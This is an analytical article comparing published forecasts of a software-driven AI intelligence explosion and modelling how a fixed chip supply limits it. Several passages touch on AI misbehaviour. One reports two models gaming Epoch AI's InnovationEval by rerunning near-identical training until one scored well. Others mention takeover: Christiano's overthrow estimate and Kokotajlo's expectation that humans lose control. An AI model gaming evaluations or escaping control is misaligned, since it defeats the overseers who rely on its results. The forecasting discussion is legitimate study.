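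A simple example shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose the pace of progress doubles each time the models improve by an amount that used to take two years. After the first doubling, the next such gain takes one year. The ones after it take six months, three months and so on, so the whole series takes two years. But if software progress can never exceed about six times its old pace, the pace can double only once or twice more. METR's estimate covers roughly the first doubling, which happens in both cases.

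Mowshowitz found the result unsurprising, and noted that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Several other forecasters brought their dates forward after reading the assessment. The assessment is a good reason to expect capable AI researchers sooner, but there is only indirect public evidence about how far those researchers could improve software without new chips.

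### Compute never stopped growing

If the supply of chips had been fixed, Anthropic would have lost a source of progress at once. Cotra's arithmetic can be used to estimate the loss. Suppose training compute used to contribute half of all progress, and software now improves three times as fast. If training compute stopped growing, overall progress would fall from twice its old pace to 1.5 times. If compute used to contribute a third, and overall progress had still doubled, the pace would fall to about 1.7 times. Progress would then probably slow further, because experiment compute would also have stopped growing while ideas kept getting harder to find.

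Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world's stock of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's plans that a lack of money is unlikely to be the first thing to halt this growth.

However, the leading labs' computing power can't grow faster than the rest of the world's indefinitely. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects that once the top labs use a much larger share, their growth will depend more directly on how many chips the world can make, and could slow.

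That slowdown would come closer to the fixed-compute case than anything observed so far. Overall capability scores would then be misleading, because slower growth in training compute alone would make them fall behind. A better measure would be the pace of software progress at a company whose AI workforce was still growing faster than its supply of chips.

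## The forecasts side by side (April 2025 to November 2026)

By November 2026, published estimates of the chance of an intelligence explosion ranged from about 10% to more than 50%. They differ partly because the forecasters answered different questions. Several forecasters assume that AI does all AI research and ask how far software would improve with a fixed supply of chips. Others ask what will happen by a certain date, so their estimates also depend on how soon AI can do the research and how many chips companies add in the meantime.

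Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) present the best-known fast forecast as a story, *AI 2027*. During 2027, the AI of a fictional company, OpenBrain, goes from automating all coding to superintelligence. OpenBrain also builds the largest data centres in the world, so its compute grows considerably. When they published the story in April 2025, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

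Their group, the AI Futures Project, shortened its forecasts on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development a great deal. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

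In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, August 2025), Davidson and Houlden hold compute fixed and suppose that a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They think software improvements alone would then probably deliver more than three years' worth of AI progress within one year, but probably not more than ten.

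Two more forecasts from November 2026 are about superintelligence in general. Patel expects it by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows AI down (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026).

| Forecaster and date | Event | Time limit | Compute fixed? | Probability |
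|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, early 2025 | Software can improve more than 500-fold beyond its trend | None | Yes | About 50% |
| Erdil, April 2025 | Algorithms improve ten times as fast as before for at least a few months | Within ten years | Nearly (may double) | About 10% |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence | During 2027 | No | None given (most likely year) |
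| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | More than 3 years of AI progress in under a year | Starts when AI takes over research | Yes | About 60% |
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | More than 10 years of AI progress in under a year | Starts when AI takes over research | Yes | About 20% |
| Ho, Epoch AI, early 2026 | Software improves 100,000-fold in a year | None (assumes AI does the research) | Counts software gains only | About 15% |
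| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | No | "Likely" |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | No | 35–65% |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | No | None given (expected) |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Within a year | No | About 33% |
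| Erdil, November 2026 | Software explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | Yes | About 20% |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | Not specified | Over 50% |

### Which figures measure the same thing

The forecasts by Greenblatt, Ho, and Davidson and Houlden are the most comparable, since all of them estimate how far software would improve once AI does the research. Davidson and Houlden count each tenfold increase in effective compute as one ordinary year of progress, so their three years of progress equal a 1,000-fold gain, and Ho's five orders of magnitude equal five years. Interpolating between Davidson and Houlden's probabilities for three and ten years gives roughly 40% for five years, compared with Ho's 15%. Greenblatt's 500-fold gain should be the easiest to reach, because it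 is the smallest and has no time limit, yet Greenblatt gives it a slightly lower probability than Davidson and Houlden give their 1,000-fold gain.

Erdil's 10% from 2025 includes the chance that AI won't be able to do the research by 2035, which makes it look much more sceptical than it is. If AI can do all remote work by then, his figures allow up to a one-in-three chance of the tenfold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden's assumptions imply a 42% chance that software progress at least starts out ten times as fast as before. Some of those speed-ups would fade before lasting the few months that Erdil requires, but the 42% also leaves out cases where progress starts more slowly and reaches that pace later. The two forecasts of a tenfold speed-up are fairly close.

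The AI Futures Project's dates are for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. Ho's 15% is about what happens afterwards, so a person could accept it and still expect such AI in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains that people who compare "timelines" often have different events in mind. They may mean the first AI with some ability, the moment humans drop out of AI research, or the point after which human decisions no longer matter. Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

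### How Forethought gets returns above 1

Davidson and Houlden's model is a convenient place to look for the source of the disagreement because it has a separate setting for each of the main inputs. One is the returns to research, *r*. They start with Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for computer vision and adjust it five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | | 1.4 |
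| Efficient training also produces more capable AI researchers | × 2 | 2.8 |
| AI also improves after pre-training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger hardware to invent algorithms for | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI takes over the research | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

They treat the result as uncertain by a factor of three in either direction and conclude that progress has about a 60% chance of accelerating after its initial jump.

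The doubling in the second row is a guess about how useful a more capable AI is. In this model, software doubles when it becomes as useful as twice as many copies of the same AI researcher. Small machine-learning experiments suggested that doubling training efficiency produces about 1.7 such doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill divide their returns by three to allow for fixed compute, while Davidson and Houlden reduce theirs by only a quarter. If Davidson and Houlden had also divided by three, their final estimate would be about 0.5 instead of 1.2. But Ho and Whitfill make no upward adjustment for more capable researchers or for gains after pre-training. Together, those adjustments would multiply *r* by 2.9, nearly cancelling the division by three.

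How much to correct the estimate for compute depends on whether the number of useful experiments grew in the past, and nobody outside the companies has the data to determine that. If the number stayed constant, as Davidson and Houlden think it roughly did near the frontier, the historical data already show what researchers can do without more experiments, and the estimate needs no correction. If it grew along with the number of chips, the estimate needs a large correction.

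### The initial jump and the compute bottleneck

The model also needs to know how much faster software would improve on the day AI took over. Davidson and Houlden collected several estimates of what a 900-fold increase in research labour would do to the pace of software progress:

- 10 times as fast, from asking AI researchers about the total effect
- 28 times, from asking them about each source of the speed-up separately
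- 21 times, from researchers' guesses about working with less compute
- 15 times, from a Cobb-Douglas formula

They chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have made the easiest improvements.

The forecast behind *AI 2027* has a much wider range. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a fivefold speed-up from AI that matches the best human coders, and a 417-fold speed-up from AI that also matches the best human researchers. Most of the difference comes from better judgement about which experiments to run. The AI in Davidson and Houlden's model is probably closer to the coder-level AI, and their model gives only about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median scenario behind *AI 2027*.

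A shortage of experiments would lower the initial jump, but it would slow later progress far more. Davidson and Houlden's model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, and with every input at its median, three years' worth of progress takes a little over seven months. At an elasticity of 0.7, the figure for manufacturing, and with equal weights on labour and compute, 900 times the labour makes research 4.5 times as fast, and further labour adds almost nothing. If ideas still became harder to find at the model's median rate, the first year would produce roughly one year's worth of progress, and three years' worth would take more than 15 years.

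The company would thus start at roughly the pace it used to achieve with growing compute, then fall behind that pace. The initial speed-ups of 4.5 and 8 differ by less than a factor of two, and Davidson and Houlden themselves consider 4.5 plausible. The forecasts diverge because research labour keeps adding to the pace under only one of the two assumptions.

### How far software can improve

AI can't keep improving its own software once that software is as efficient as physics and mathematics allow. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software would be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from that limit when AI took over the research.

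The first part of the estimate compares machines with people. If a company trained its AI researchers with 10<sup>28</sup> operations, and a person learns with about 10<sup>24</sup>, machine training could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. This figure has a margin of a factor of 100 either way. The remaining 4 to 10 orders of magnitude would come from improving on the brain. For example, human experts spend only a small part of their lives studying the relevant subject, and even good teaching material could be much better. AI copies could also share what they have learned without putting it into words.

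They consider this one of the model's most uncertain inputs, and some of the gains may overlap. Epoch AI has documented a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2, but has not documented a much larger gain over any period. By default, the growth model GATE limits software improvement to 10,000 times the 2025 level. That limit would rule out both Ho's 100,000-fold year and ten years' worth of progress from software alone. It would just allow three years' worth, if companies had not used up much of the improvement before AI took over.

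Davidson and Houlden's probability drops from 60% for three years of progress to 20% for ten because the larger gain has stricter requirements. An initial jump that fades slowly is enough for three years. For ten, software's limits probably have to be more than ten orders of magnitude away, and returns have to stay high until software is close to them.

### Chan and colleagues' tenfold speed-up

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's estimates of returns to calculate how soon progress might become dramatically faster. They took the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, which came from counts of research papers in three fields of AI. They found that if returns stayed at these levels and nothing else held research back, software would be improving ten times as fast about a year and a half after full automation.

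They start from the Jones equation with research labour proportional to software quality, A. Averaging the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39 and:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = cA<sup>λ−β</sup> = cA<sup>0.39</sup>

Here c is a constant. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The growth rate has risen tenfold after log<sub>2</sub>(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the rate they take from recent estimates of training efficiency, and add up the shrinking intervals:

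4.5 × (1 − 0.76<sup>9</sup>) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After that, software would make an ordinary year's progress in about five weeks.

The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts at today's pace even though the same paper estimates that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI needs no more of it than current models. If the pace jumped eightfold at the start, which is Davidson and Houlden's median estimate, the 17 months would shrink to about two.

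But the calculation leaves out compute, a simplification that Chan and colleagues mention. Ho and Whitfill's correction gives compute two thirds of the weight, which reduces the effective λ from 1.40 to 0.47. With β still at 1.01, each doubling would take about 1.46 times as long as the one before, and the same nine doublings would take more than 23 years.

A much smaller correction would also prevent acceleration, because in this calculation progress slows down if compute has a weight above about 28%. Even Greenblatt, who thinks an explosion is about as likely as not, has given compute a weight of 40 to 45%. The tenfold figure is therefore sound only if experiments need less compute as software improves, or if AI labour can replace experiments much more easily than the Cobb-Douglas formula allows.

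Changing λ alone also moves the date, and a λ of 1.40 is implausibly high. With returns still at 1.39 but a λ of 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use, progress would take about three years to become ten times as fast.

### The AI Futures Project's new dates

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates had been moving later before they moved earlier. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the story's numerical predictions with events and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the story's year of takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026, newer data had raised the figure to about 75%, so takeoff would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028.

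METR's November assessment of Anthropic changed the group's view more than any other evidence. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the story did not reach until five months later. Less than three months before the assessment, their model had given this less than a 4% chance even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive. Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had thought there was about an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

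They then estimated the new date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much staff think AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
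| Keep only runs of their earlier model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

These results agree fairly well, but most depend on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's own figures, so an error in either would affect several results at once. Tadepalli's later reasoning implies that AI without extra research compute would have made progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues also could not establish why their earlier model failed so badly within three months, so it could fail again, in either direction.

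The trends in the table concern when AI will be able to replace researchers. Lifland and colleagues also cite a simple model by Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year, but that model assumes a software-only explosion. Their update is therefore strong evidence against Erdil's 2025 view that AI would take over research slowly, but much weaker evidence on whether a fixed supply of chips would stop an explosion afterwards.

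### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed their forecasts with Patel on 27 November 2026. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much the two agreed. Both thought the gap between a probability of about 20% and one of more than 50% was not huge, and that either was high enough to require a serious plan.

Erdil said the main difference between them was how much each believed in a software-only singularity, in which he assumed that compute and the supply of non-synthetic data would stay roughly fixed. He thought the evidence was too weak to give this more than a 10 to 20% chance of happening in the next three years.

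Kokotajlo thought automation was slightly more likely than not to be complete in 2027. He expected progress to accelerate a great deal after that, though he was somewhat uncertain. Current weaknesses, such as AI needing far more data than people do, would then disappear fairly quickly. He expected humans to lose control of AI within a couple of years unless the companies slowed down substantially.

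Kokotajlo and Erdil could agree completely about automation and still give these probabilities. If both thought there was a 75% chance of automating AI research early enough, Kokotajlo's figure would require at least a two-in-three chance that automation led to an explosion in time, while Erdil's would imply a chance of between 13% and 27%. The same disagreement about returns and experiments separates the models.

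Erdil's own forecast has changed more than the percentages alone show, because the new one covers a shorter period and a more extreme event. Spread evenly over the years, 10% within ten years is about 1% a year, while 10 to 20% within three years is about 3.5 to 7% a year. In 2025, a few months of tenfold progress would have counted, but the explosion he described in November could deliver ten years of progress in six months.

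He has also moved his longer-term dates, though by less. In the 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker can by around 2045. His median for full automation is now 2040. If "full automation" includes physical work, his forecast has shifted by more than five years.

Some of Erdil's earlier doubts have become harder to maintain. He had expected AI research to be about as hard to automate as remote work in general, but AI has taken over coding and parts of research at the leading companies much sooner than other office work. In 2025 he pointed to a model stuck in a Pokémon game, but he now predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. These developments probably explain part of the increase, since they make it more likely that AI can do the research before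 2029. They do not address his other doubt, about what AI could achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

### What mathematics implies about AI research

Patel's forecast changed more than Erdil's, mainly because of mathematics. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel thought AI was at most a couple of years from matching the best human AI researchers.

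AI had improved extremely fast at mathematics. In 2023, Patel writes, a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 it solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. It did this by persisting and by connecting ideas from distant fields. Ord has argued that there is still very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities.

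Patel then argues that this kind of ability is worth more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, and they value many solved problems mostly for the theories they inspire. AI companies mainly want to know whether a method makes training cheaper or models smarter, and deep learning has advanced for 15 years without much new theory. Testing thousands of unremarkable ideas could therefore be extremely valuable. Patel cites the researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

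Several readers objected that AI research lacks anything as clear as a proof. Someone has to choose a measure of progress, and AI may learn to raise the score without becoming more capable. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that many good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether it could work out general relativity having read nothing written after 1700. Improvements in learning methods also tend to apply broadly. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also works for images and much else.

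Those measures are harder to cheat than a single benchmark, but research is still harder to check than mathematics, where a proof checker rejects invalid proofs no matter how many are submitted. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, two leading models raised their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance.

The more important difference for the dispute about fixed chips is that mathematics needs almost no experiments. A computer can check a proof with little computation, so a company can turn more AI labour directly into more theorems. An idea for training a frontier model may need a large run before anyone knows whether it works, and Chan and colleagues note that the largest runs can take three months or more. Fast progress in mathematics therefore shows how much AI can do when thinking is the scarce input, but it can't show what happens when experiments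 are scarce.

Patel had answered a version of this objection in 2025 by pointing out that more efficient software allows more experiments on the same chips. The later reply about data adds to that answer. The data in Patel and Han's study of pre-training improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do this work without expertise in other subjects, and the study suggests that they can test much of it on small models. It cost at most about $100,000 in computing. If most future gains are of this kind, a shortage of large experiments matters less.

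Patel's evidence for AI's growing role in research also poses a problem for this view. The heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents per person a day at the start of the summer of 2026 to over $7,000 by the end of August. At that rate, one researcher's agents cost around $2 million a year. OpenAI can buy more chips to run them, but a company with a fixed number of chips would have to take the computing power from its experiments or training runs.

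Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. That progress took about six years and required enormous growth in compute as well as better software. Interpolating between Davidson and Houlden's figures gives roughly a one-in-three chance that software alone would match it in a year. Patel's forecast doesn't require the number of chips to stay fixed, so it can be right even if software alone would fall well short.
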